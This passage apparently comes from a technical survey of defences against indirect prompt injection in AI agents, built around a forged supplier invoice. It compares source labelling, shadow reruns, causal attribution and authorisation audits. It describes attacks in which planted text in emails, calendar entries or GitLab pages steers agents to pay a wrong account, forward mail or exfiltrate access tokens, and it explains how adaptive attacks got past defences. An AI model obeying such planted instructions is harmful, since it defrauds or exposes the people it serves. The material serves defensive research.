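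Sometimes the model's next step depends on information in the hidden text. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model, restrict the form of the answer, and read the result. The label then records the answer's type as well as its source. A yes-or-no answer from a hostile email carries one bit, which is too little to convey an instruction, so a policy can allow it where it would block free text. One bit can still do damage, though, for example if a forged email leads the quarantined model to return a false yes when queried about whether Marlow has changed banks.

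The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which means no secret value passes directly to somewhere an outsider can see it. An outsider might still infer something about a secret from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues thought a guarantee against such inferences would be too restrictive to be practical.

In their AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with the policies off and none with them on, after Costa and colleagues discounted three that the benchmark had counted but they judged harmless. The policies had a large effect on ordinary work:

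| Tasks completed with no attack | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column gives the results when one untrusted document taints the whole context. Hiding text recovered some of the loss in every category except travel, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

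The labels do not cover whether the agent looked at the right evidence. In one banking run, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent looked only at dates and amounts, which were trusted, and decided that a large payment was suspicious. It changed the password without reading the payment's description, which was the evidence it most needed. The policy correctly allowed the change because no untrusted text had affected the decision.

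### Agent-Sentry: learning which sources are normal

Someone has to write the policies for CaMeL and FIDES. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, try to avoid this by learning from earlier runs which sources normally supply each argument. Their software represents each run as a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls. An arrow connects two nodes when one supplied an argument to the other. The software also records whether the agent copied the argument's value word for word, derived it from something else or generated it.

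One measurement on this graph is the number of consecutive untrusted steps behind an argument, which Sequeira and Iqbal call its untrusted hop depth. For each source c of the argument:

```
depth(c) = 0                      if c is the user's request or a trusted tool
depth(c) = 1 + (largest depth among the sources
                of c's own arguments)   if c is an untrusted tool
```

The argument's depth is the largest depth among its sources. If the agent found the invoice by searching for words from the user's request, the account number 9082 has a depth of 1. If the email instead contained only a link, and the agent followed it to a web page with the number, the depth would be 2. Sequeira and Iqbal regard this as a sign that an attacker has passed the value through several sources to disguise it. However, the count stops at any trusted tool. If the firm trusts its agent's notes, a number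 that went from a hostile email into a note and then into a payment would have a depth of 0.

Hop depth is one of 17 features that a classifier uses to allow a call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, the software checks sensitive values such as account numbers against a list from past benign runs. A language model then judges any calls still unresolved.

Sequeira and Iqbal tested this on 5,380 recorded runs of tasks that a language model had generated for the purpose. The system allowed 96.4% of honest runs, blocked 96.8% of attacks, and needed the language-model judge for only 3.1% of decisions. It did less well on runs from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, when it hadn't learned from either, allowing 64.4% of honest runs and blocking 90.9% of attacks. The paper's headline figures for those benchmarks are 95.1% and 94.3%, but those come from a rule-based version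 that Sequeira and Iqbal fitted and tested on the same runs.

A more basic weakness is that the agent's own model labels the source of each argument, and a hijacked model could mislabel it. The software guards against this by searching earlier untrusted results for each argument's value, which would catch a copied account number but not a decision that the email influenced. Sequeira and Iqbal also concede that the judge may miss a realistic fake invoice in which only the account number is wrong.

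### Source labels inside the model

A different proposal builds the labels into the model. Role tags are a weak signal; Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage outweighed its tag. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) gives each token a source label that the model receives separately from the text, so an attacker cannot imitate it by writing in a particular style. The four labels, called rings, are 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted content.

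The label enters the model in two places. First, the model adds a learned vector for the ring to the vector that represents the token. Second, the ring changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. A standard transformer scores a pair of tokens i and j by their content alone. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two rings:

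```
score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d  +  B[ring(i), ring(j)]
```

Here q and k are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens, and d is their dimension. B is a four-by-four table that the model learns in training. Before the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set most of the table's entries to zero, but they set the entries for the model's or the user's tokens attending to untrusted tokens to a large negative value. The model then draws very little from untrusted text, however that text is worded.

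Researchers retrained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and tested it on three sets of attacks unlike those in its training. At most 0.03% succeeded, compared with 17% to 24% against the original model. An attack that used the model's internal weights to search for effective wording succeeded 1.44% of the time, down from 50.71%. When the researchers set component B to zero in the finished model, between 68% and 90% of attacks in the three sets succeeded, which shows that most of the protection comes from B.

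These results are hard to apply to the invoice because of how Zhang and colleagues assigned the labels. In the training data and the matching test set, they labelled the surrounding document as trusted and only the planted instruction as untrusted. The firm's software could not separate the two within an email. It would have to put the whole message in ring 3, and the model might then ignore the amount due along with the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design also suppresses legitimate content in ring 3, and suggest using more rings. They report that the retrained Llama answered general requests about as well as the original, but that test did not measure whether it could use a document without obeying instructions inside it.

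### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The most common complaint about source labels is that they make agents less useful, particularly when an agent must read something before it can decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues found that 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks were of this kind, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a finding that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. In their own comparison across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but had a utility of 31.0%, and it took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with about 4.3 for Agent-Sentry. In their study of injection threats, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency.

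Supporters reply that fewer tasks are lost as models become better at writing plans and handling variables, as the results for o1, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest. FIDES's restricted questions should also help, though Costa and colleagues left that feature out of their AgentDojo tests. Some of the lost tasks are ones an agent should not complete unaided. Garby and colleagues quote the designers of a similar system, TypeGuard, who observed that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, a firm might reasonably want its software to stop and ask before paying an account number taken from an unverified email.

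Garby and colleagues propose another remedy, endorsement, which is an explicit command that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. The model must write any endorsements into its plan before it sees outside data, so an attacker's text cannot prompt one, and a reviewer can find them all by reading the plan. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

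In both of those failures, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the software would have blocked the theft, but also every honest payment of the same kind. The label is correct in both the honest run and the theft, since the account number came from the file each time. Garby and colleagues conclude that this is a limit of information-flow control in general. An attack of this type also succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, though CaMeL's designers placed it outside the threats the system was meant to stop.

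### Labels that are wrong from the start

Even a proved guarantee depends on developers labelling the sources correctly. If the firm marks everything its agent wrote as trusted, the eight-month-old note goes straight into the planner's context, and a line from a hostile email could go with it. The directory's trusted label would be just as misleading if an attacker had got into the finance system. Published tests provide little evidence of how often this would happen. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That gave them a clear baseline, but a firm has no list of the fields attackers will use.

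Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinating agent handled the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent's planner added the email to the outside address, even though all three agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

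Their solution gives each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to values in the data channel. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The change reduced the share of professional tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

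Supporters can fairly say that a list of sources is much easier to check than a model's behaviour, and that a firm can treat any source missing from the list as untrusted. This default is sensible, but it brings back the problem of over-tainting, because the agent can then do less with each unlisted source.

### What a refusal gives away

Blocking a call can reveal information, because the agent learns that the software refused. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of a prompt-injected agent that tries to read a protected password file. The software denies the request, but the wording of the denial shows that the file exists, and the agent emails that fact to the attacker. The email carries no label from the file, because the agent never read the file.

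Chinaei proposes an Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) that checks every tool call against a graph of the run, which includes both successful and denied calls. When ARM denies a call, it adds an edge from the denial to the next call, so that a policy can treat the next call as possibly influenced by the denial. ARM also ranks sources in five levels, from lowest to highest: tool descriptions, untrusted tool results, trusted tool results, user input and system instructions. A value with several sources gets the lowest of their levels.

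In the Marlow case, ARM might block the payment to 9082, and the agent might then email the supplier that the new details do not match the firm's records. A forger who controls the mailbox would learn from this email that the firm checks invoices against a directory. ARM could catch the email, but it could also hold up the same email to an honest supplier, even though a careful bookkeeper would send it.

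Chinaei accepts such false alarms for the sake of caution. In his tests, ARM blocked all three attack scenarios and a simpler tracker missed all three, but three scenarios are too few to show how often ARM would interrupt legitimate work. ARM adds its edge because one call came after another, without testing whether the refusal changed what the agent did.

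## The case for testing what the action depended on

Supporters of counterfactual testing want the investigator to rerun the decision without the suspect text, or with a weakened version of it, to see whether the text affected what the agent did. Logs and source labels don't show this. If the agent pays 9082 just as often without the old note, the note probably didn't affect the payment, however suspicious it looks.

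Reading the log more closely is no substitute for testing. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) proves a limit on what anyone can learn from the log alone. Suppose either of two stored notes could have caused a payment, and the investigator initially considers them equally likely. If the log would look the same in both cases, the investigator will blame the wrong note half the time. If the possible logs differ slightly, the error rate is still at least (1 − ε)/2, where ε is an upper limit on how far the two distributions of logs differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. When ε is 0.1, the error rate is at least 45%. Language models that read transcripts have also done poorly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best of them identified the responsible step about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems.

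### Removing the email's orders but keeping its facts

Let H be the agent's context, c the tool call and x the suspect input. Because models choose partly at random, the test compares probabilities:

```
effect of x on c  =  P(c | H)  −  P(c | H without x)
```

Suppose the firm reruns the Marlow decision 20 times with the full context and 20 times without the old note. The agent pays account 9082 in 19 of the first set and one of the second, so the estimated effect of the note is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. When the firm removes the email instead, the agent never pays 9082, which gives a larger effect of 0.95. But removing an honest invoice would also prevent payment, because an agent can't pay an account number it has never seen. Deletion shows that the agent used the email, but not whether the email supplied a fact or gave an order.

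He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to separate the two. They imagine a context H⁰ in which outside text still supplies facts but has lost its power to direct the agent, and they define the text's control effect on a tool call as

```
CE(c)  =  log P(c | H)  −  log P(c | H⁰)
```

A value near zero means the user's request and the bare facts were enough to produce the call. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.009, the control effect is log 100, or about 4.6, which means outside text was steering the agent.

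Nobody can construct H⁰ exactly. Companies that host models often don't reveal the probabilities, and cutting only the words that prompted a call would require already knowing which words those were. AttriGuard therefore rewrites all outside text the same way, regardless of which call the agent proposed, and checks whether the agent proposes the call again.

### AttriGuard step by step

AttriGuard intercepts each tool call before it runs, after a helper model has rewritten everything the agent's tools returned. The rewriting has three levels. Level 1 turns JSON and other code-like structures into plain sentences, because agents tend to treat such structures as tool calls. Level 2 also turns commands into third-person statements. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. Level 3 also removes reasons that make an action look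 necessary, such as a claim that the task cannot finish without a payment. Most of the tests by He and colleagues used level 2.

The agent's own model then makes the decision again with the rewritten text. This second run, the shadow run, keeps the user's request and the agent's real past actions, and its tool calls never take effect. If the shadow agent started from the beginning instead, it might take a different route for harmless reasons, and after ten steps nobody could compare the two runs.

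Finally, AttriGuard compares the calls. It blocks the original call if the shadow run did not use the same tool, and allows it if the shadow run used the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, a language model reviews both versions alongside the user's request and decides whether the original still fits the task. This lets through a summary with slightly different wording but should catch a changed recipient. When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent gets an empty result with a warning and carries on.

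Suppose the forged Marlow email also ordered the agent to send the firm's supplier list to an outside address. In the rewritten email, the order becomes a remark about sending a list. The shadow agent, whose user only wanted an invoice paid, would probably ignore it, and AttriGuard would block the message. But "The text states that customers should use account 9082" is still a good reason to pay 9082, so AttriGuard would probably allow the payment. If the forger had changed only the digits of the account number, there would be no order to weaken.

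The defence by He and colleagues is not meant to cover cases like this, in which the user leaves a critical argument entirely to content that an attacker can alter. They dropped 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack targeted only the agent's written answer.

### What the tests found

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on two benchmarks, and compared it with 13 other defences. The fixed attacks ranged from a crude order to ignore previous instructions to a message that carried the user's forged signature and named the tools to call. On AgentDojo, AttriGuard cut the success rate of these attacks to 0%. They reported that it reduced benign utility by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. With Llama, utility on travel tasks fell by roughly 20%, because long chains of tool calls gave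 the two runs more chances to differ harmlessly.

The paper's abstract gives the 0% figure for both benchmarks, but in its own results on the second, Agent Security Bench, the average attack success rate with AttriGuard was between 17% and 52%, depending on the model. For Llama, it fell only from 43.9% to 38.2%. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it.

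With GPT-4.1-mini, stronger rewriting stopped more attacks of one type but lowered benign utility. Those attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time at level 1 and never at levels 2 or 3, while benign utility fell from 76.5% to 70.6% and then 67.7%. Benign utility fell to 61.8% when the agent had to work from the rewritten text itself, which is a good argument for using that text only in the shadow run.

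He and colleagues also built an attacker designed around how the defence worked, with up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. Against Gemini 2.5, it beat AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for PromptArmor, 52.5% for PIGuard and 82.0% for MELON. Against Llama, it beat AttriGuard in 9.8% of cases and the other defences in 24.6% to 55.7%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini did not increase its success rate against AttriGuard. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had reduced the instruction to a hint that the site had more information, and following up a hint looks like part of the user's task.

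CaMeL was the only other defence in the main comparison to stop every fixed attack on both models:

| | No defence | AttriGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5: tasks completed, no attack | 57.6% | 67.4% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5: tasks completed under attack | 42.7% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5: fixed attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5: seconds per task | 11.5 | 32.4 | 165.5 |
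| Llama 3.3: tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 54.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.3: tasks completed under attack | 47.7% | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.3: fixed attacks that succeeded | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3: seconds per task | 14.2 | 41.2 | 105.4 |

On Llama, CaMeL also used about 90,000 input tokens per task, compared with AttriGuard's 45,000, though that count leaves out the helper model. AttriGuard is the more practical of the two on these models. But its protection has no structural guarantee, and He and colleagues did not run their adaptive attacker against CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that newer models also lose less task performance with CaMeL.

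### Less flattering results from other researchers

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested AttriGuard on 24 matched pairs of actions. In each pair, the user had authorised one action, such as a transfer to Alice, but not the other, such as a transfer to Mallory. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The weak point was the shadow run, because AttriGuard automatically allows a call if the shadow run makes an identical one. That happened for 138 of 240 unauthorised calls but only 70 of 240 authorised ones.

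AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent run to the end on 14 tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The results depended heavily on what the agent did after a block. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of 13 blocked unauthorised calls, but after none of the nine blocked calls that the user had authorised.

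*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested AttriGuard and CaMeL on an agent that chooses among search results. AttriGuard caused a 6.9% loss on benign cases, which the paper describes as "of the same order as its protection". CaMeL's strict policy refused every benign case because it treats all search results as untrusted.

### AgentSentry: repairing the context and carrying on

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use the same idea at a different point. (AgentSentry is unrelated to Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry, which learns normal sources from past runs.) Each time a tool returns something, the software can run the next decision in four versions:

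| | Outside text as received | Outside text after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| The user's real request | What the agent is about to do | Whether it would still do so |
| A probe in place of the request | What the outside text is trying to make the agent do | Whether that attempt has gone |

The probe instructs the model to report any passage meant to take control, along with the action it would lead to. The software then cuts only those passages. It raises an alarm if this removes both the agent's pending action and the action the probe exposed. It also checks for a gradual shift over three tool results, and for a later action that matches one the probe exposed earlier.

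In one test, a calendar entry contained instructions for the agent to read the user's email, forward it to an attacker and delete the evidence. The probe detected this at once, but AgentSentry let the agent's next two steps run because they were ordinary and the agent still proposed them after the cleaning. At the third step, the agent proposed reading the unread email, but it no longer did so after the cleaning. AgentSentry blocked that step, and the agent finished creating the lunch appointment the user had asked for.

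None of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded on any of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max). The software intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of benign tasks and roughly doubled the running time. On the office suite, the agent completed 92.3% of attacked tasks when it continued after an alarm with the repair, but 55.4% when the software stopped at the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues also reran AttriGuard and recorded average attack success rates of 1.5% to 7.3% and wrongful interventions in 21% to 26% of benign tasks. These figures are much worse than those He and colleagues published. The gap in attack success may be partly because Zhang and colleagues used the whole benchmark, including the kinds of case He and colleagues had excluded.

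AgentSentry sometimes fails on longer runs, in which an attacker's text may sit in memory or arrive in pieces before it has any effect. Of 96 attacks built to test this, 11 succeeded. Of 19 working attacks tailored to the defence, two got past it, and both stated a false recipient as fact. The altered digits on the Marlow invoice are the same kind of attack.

### CausalTrace: a counterfactual worked out on a graph

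Rerunning the agent at every step takes a lot of computation. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, ICML 2026) proposes CausalTrace, a system that builds a causal graph from the record of a run. The graph's edges show where one step used another's data, where trust passed from one step to the next, and where one step made another possible. CausalTrace then uses Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effect of an intervention from a causal model, to estimate whether the harm would have happened if the injection had been blocked.

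Mothukuri and Parizi give the example of a user who asks an agent to add a reaction to a GitLab issue. The page contains a hidden instruction to create an access token and send it to an attacker. Opening the settings page and creating a token are both normal on GitLab, so a filter that checks one action at a time may miss the attack. The graph shows a path from the hidden text to the outgoing message, and the user requested none of the steps along it. Mothukuri and Parizi report that CausalTrace beats content filters, recovers most of the links in an attack chain and needs few calls to a language model.

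However, the answer depends on the graph. If the software draws no edge from the old note to the Marlow payment, the calculation will rule out the note as a cause, even if the agent would have acted differently without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a claim needs an actual rerun, or at least a method checked against actual reruns.

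### When either of two documents would have been enough

Even a perfect rerun can give a misleading result if the investigator removes one input at a time. Suppose the forger sent two emails with the same instruction to use account 9082, and either would have persuaded the agent. Removing one email changes nothing because the other is still there. Each email therefore gets a score of zero, and the firm concludes that neither mattered.

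The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a more sensible answer. The investigator starts with neither email, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each adds to the probability of the bad payment. Let v be that probability for a given set of emails:

```
v(neither) = 0     v(A) = 1     v(B) = 1     v(A and B) = 1

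Order A, B:   A adds 1 − 0 = 1     B adds 1 − 1 = 0
Order B, A:   B adds 1 − 0 = 1     A adds 1 − 1 = 0

Shapley value of A = (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2
Shapley value of B = (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2
```

Shah also considered the opposite case, in which a failure happens only if two bad steps both occur. Removing either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible and the scores add up to 2. Shapley values again divide the responsibility equally. In a simulated run with this structure, Shah's software estimated roughly zero for a third step that played no part, and 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps, compared with a correct total of 0.91.

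| | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The firm therefore can't tell from Shapley values alone which situation it was in, so it should also look at the removal results. If the payment needed both the forged email and the old note, deleting the note would have prevented it. If the forger sent two emails that were each sufficient, a filter that caught only one would not have stopped the payment.

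The number of runs the calculation needs also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs have 16 possible combinations, which at 20 runs each means 320 runs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations. Shah's software keeps the computation within a set limit by sampling some of the orders at random.

Philosophers call the case of the two emails overdetermination. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed it in their 2005 definition of actual causation, which is meant to determine whether one particular event caused another. Simplified, A is a cause of the payment if both occurred and the payment depends on A under some setting of the other factors. The investigator may therefore suppose that B never arrived. The agent then pays 9082 with A and does not pay it without A, so A counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does B. To limit which settings the investigator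 can choose, the definition also requires that, with A in place, the payment still occurs under the imagined setting and keeps occurring as other factors return to their actual values. The cause also can't include anything superfluous.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version, under which the investigator may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Since B did arrive, A alone no longer passes the test. The cause is A and B together, and each is part of it. Under either version, the firm can't dismiss an email just because removing it made no difference.

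*CausalFlow* (2026) is inspired by Halpern and Pearl but leaves out the imagined setting. It replaces one step of a failed run with corrections from a language model and reruns everything after that step. The step scores 1 if any correction makes the run succeed and 0 otherwise. Two steps that were each enough to cause the failure would both score 0.

AttriGuard avoids the problem by weakening all outside text at once, so a second copy of the instruction does not protect the first. The drawback is that it can only trace an action to outside text in general, not to a particular email. Defences that test sources one at a time look more exposed. *Causal Armor* (Kim, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which the user's request no longer decisively supports an action. Ahad and colleagues describe the method as removing each source in turn to measure how much that source supports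 the action. An attacker who planted the same instruction twice could, in principle, make each copy look unimportant.

### Random variation between runs

An agent may act differently when it is rerun on the same inputs. Shah points out that the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should make them always choose the most likely token, because the arithmetic depends slightly on how many other requests the server is handling. Some leading models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah and colleagues saw their results vary between runs even though they had fixed everything they could.

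A single rerun is thus weak evidence about a single payment. If the agent pays 9082 in eight of ten runs with the note and five of ten without it, the difference could easily be luck, but luck would be an unlikely explanation for 80 of 100 against 50 of 100. AttriGuard makes one shadow run per decision, which is reasonable for a filter that can tolerate some mistakes, but an investigator trying to assign blame needs many more. Extra attempts make *CausalFlow*'s score more vulnerable to luck, because each correction it tries is another chance for the run to succeed by accident. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which grades diagnoses of agent failures by applying the proposed repair, avoids this by comparing success rates with and without the repair.

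Rerunning a whole sequence can also make an early step look like the cause of a change that came from a later one. If the firm replays the Marlow run from the moment the agent opened the directory, the agent also chooses the account again, and that choice alone may change the outcome. Shah proposes finding the latest step at which deciding again still significantly changes the outcome, and treating that step as the point where the agent committed itself.

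The investigator must also restore the right starting point, which is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. The final results were the same even before this fix, so checking only outcomes would have missed the error.

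The firm should first rerun the unedited history. If it replays the exact Marlow context 20 times and the agent pays 9082 only twice, either the payment was a rare accident or the replay differs from what happened. The firm would learn very little from removing the note until it knew which of these was true.

### Histories that could not have happened

An edited context may be unlike anything the agent would meet in practice. Suppose the firm deletes the old note but leaves in an earlier step where the agent wrote, "As the note advises, I'll check the invoice first." The context now refers to a missing note, and the agent's behaviour may reflect that inconsistency. A similar problem arises when a mistake has changed the outside world. If the agent had already overwritten the directory entry, a history with the mistake edited out would not match the directory that the agent can still open.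 Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend either going back to a point before the mistake or changing the history and the world together.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also list milder edits than deletion. The firm could correct the note, or replace it with an irrelevant one of the same length to see whether the advice mattered or just the presence of another document. It could also keep the note word for word but attribute it to someone else. Changing the attribution can have a large effect. In one experiment they cite, models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

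These edits still require judgement, because the choice of replacement determines the comparison. An agent that pays 4417 after one edit might pay nobody after another. A finding that "the note caused the payment" should therefore include the alternative the firm tested the note against.

### Models that are no longer available

If the company that hosts the model has withdrawn or altered it by the time of the dispute, the firm cannot run the test, however complete its log. The firm could give the same context to the successor model, but the result would show only what the successor does with the note, not what the original would do. Shah includes swapping the model among his interventions, but he does so to find out whether another model would have avoided the failure.

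A firm that expects disputes can run the tests soon after an incident, while the model is still in service. It can also use a model whose weights it holds. Shah found that runs on a local model replayed exactly when the random seed was fixed and the model handled one request at a time.

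## The case for asking which source was allowed to decide

Suppose the firm reruns the Marlow decision many times and establishes that the invoice email determined the account number. It still doesn't know whether anything went wrong, because the agent's job was to read the invoice and be influenced by it. Supporters of authorisation rules therefore ask whether the firm allowed that source to determine the account number. The email may set the amount, since the supplier knows what it is owed, but not the account, because the firm keeps a directory for that purpose. On this view, the payment to 9082 broke the rules even if a phone call later confirms the number, and a payment to 4417 would have followed them even if Marlow had closed that account.

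The definition of indirect prompt injection in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) requires that the source of the instructions have no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

How much a source influenced an agent's decision is a poor guide to whether it was allowed to decide. AttriGuard's designers give the example of a user who tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page decides who gets the email, as the user intended. *Standing, Not Truth* cites this example and an experiment by Ahad and colleagues on 24 matched cases. They changed only where a required value came from, keeping the permission, the action and its effect the same. In every case, this moved the causal score towards the range typical of attacks, and moved it further than removing the permission did. A test of influence can therefore react more to a harmless change of source than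 to a missing permission.

### Different rules for different arguments

Different arguments in the same tool call can need different trust rules. FIDES, for example, can require a trusted recipient for a message but accept an untrusted body. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a standard set of roles. Its monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role has a minimum level of trust. A value from a web page can fill a message body, which is content, but not a recipient, file path or account number, which are targets.

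PACT also includes software that drafts the rules from each tool's description. When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct roles and sources themselves, PACT made no mistakes on test cases that mixed trusted and untrusted arguments, which its design nearly guarantees. When software inferred the roles and sources for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources right. On AgentDojo, PACT blocked every attack on the three strongest of five models. It completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks on those models, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL.

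### An audit of each choice separately

A firm also needs to know whether its agent respects the rules when no monitor enforces them. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed an audit for this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They treat the choice of tool and the value of each argument as separate targets, and label every input for each target. An input is Valid if the rules let its source decide the target and it supports the right answer. It is Invalid if the rules don't let its source decide the target and it supports a competing answer. Almost everything else is Neutral. An Invalid input need not be false or malicious, and could be an outdated memory.

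If the firm's rule is that bank details come from the directory, the labels for Marlow are:

| Input | Decision to make a payment | Amount of £4,200 | Account 4417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Valid | Neutral | Neutral |
| The invoice email | Neutral | Valid | Invalid |
| The supplier directory | Neutral | Neutral | Valid |
| The old note | Neutral | Neutral | Invalid |

No single label for the whole email would be correct. The note is unusual because it contains no account number, but it still competes with the directory by advising the agent to use a different source.

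The audit had 450 tasks, each with eight inputs, one tool to choose and two arguments to fill. Liao and colleagues wrote 250 and adapted the rest from two benchmarks. For the main test, they added one statement to the context in two versions, identical except for a marker that described the source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. Some statements supported the right answer and others competed with it. In one task, the customer wanted to exchange some items, and the competing statement was that the agent should cancel the order.

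Liao and colleagues measured a model's support for the right answer in log-odds, summed over the answer's tokens. A competing statement lowered this score by an average of 2.079 when it was marked "trusted" and 1.098 when it was marked "untrusted". For a one-token answer, these falls divide the odds by eight and by three. If a model began with odds of 99 to 1 on the right answer, the trusted statement would reduce them to about 12 to 1 and the untrusted one to 33 to 1. The models therefore only partly discounted the untrusted source, which an agent that followed the rules perfectly would have ignored.

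The researchers also had five models produce the actual tool or argument. Changing only the marker changed the result in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. These figures count every change, whether or not it introduced an error. When the marker on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong, so the models mostly reacted sensibly. Even so, adding an untrusted competing statement raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. More than half of that increase came from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

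Putting the authority rules in the prompt helped, but unevenly. Without them, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9%. The rules cut Mistral's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not lower DeepSeek's.

### Right answers that depend on the wrong source

An agent can choose correctly and still depend on a source that had no authority over the choice. Suppose the firm's agent reads both the directory and the forged email, then pays the correct account, 4417. A test of outcomes would count this as a success and miss that the email had cut the odds in favor of 4417 from 99:1 to 33:1. If the directory is offline next month, the email will be the only input with an account number, and the agent will pay the account it lists, 9082.

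Liao and colleagues looked for this weakness by removing inputs in two steps. The full context had every input, the mixed context lacked one Valid input, and the clean context lacked that input and all the Invalid ones. In one task, an airline customer had authorised two bags, but an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose two bags with the full context, four with the mixed context, which lacked the customer's authorisation, and two with the clean context, which also lacked the old preference.

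This pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% by model. It links the error to the Invalid inputs as a group but not to any particular one, because the clean context removes them all at once. Liao and colleagues use Shapley values to look for combinations of inputs that matter together. Some of the errors are also forgivable, because with the authorisation gone, the agent may have had no proper basis for any answer, and a real agent could have asked the customer.

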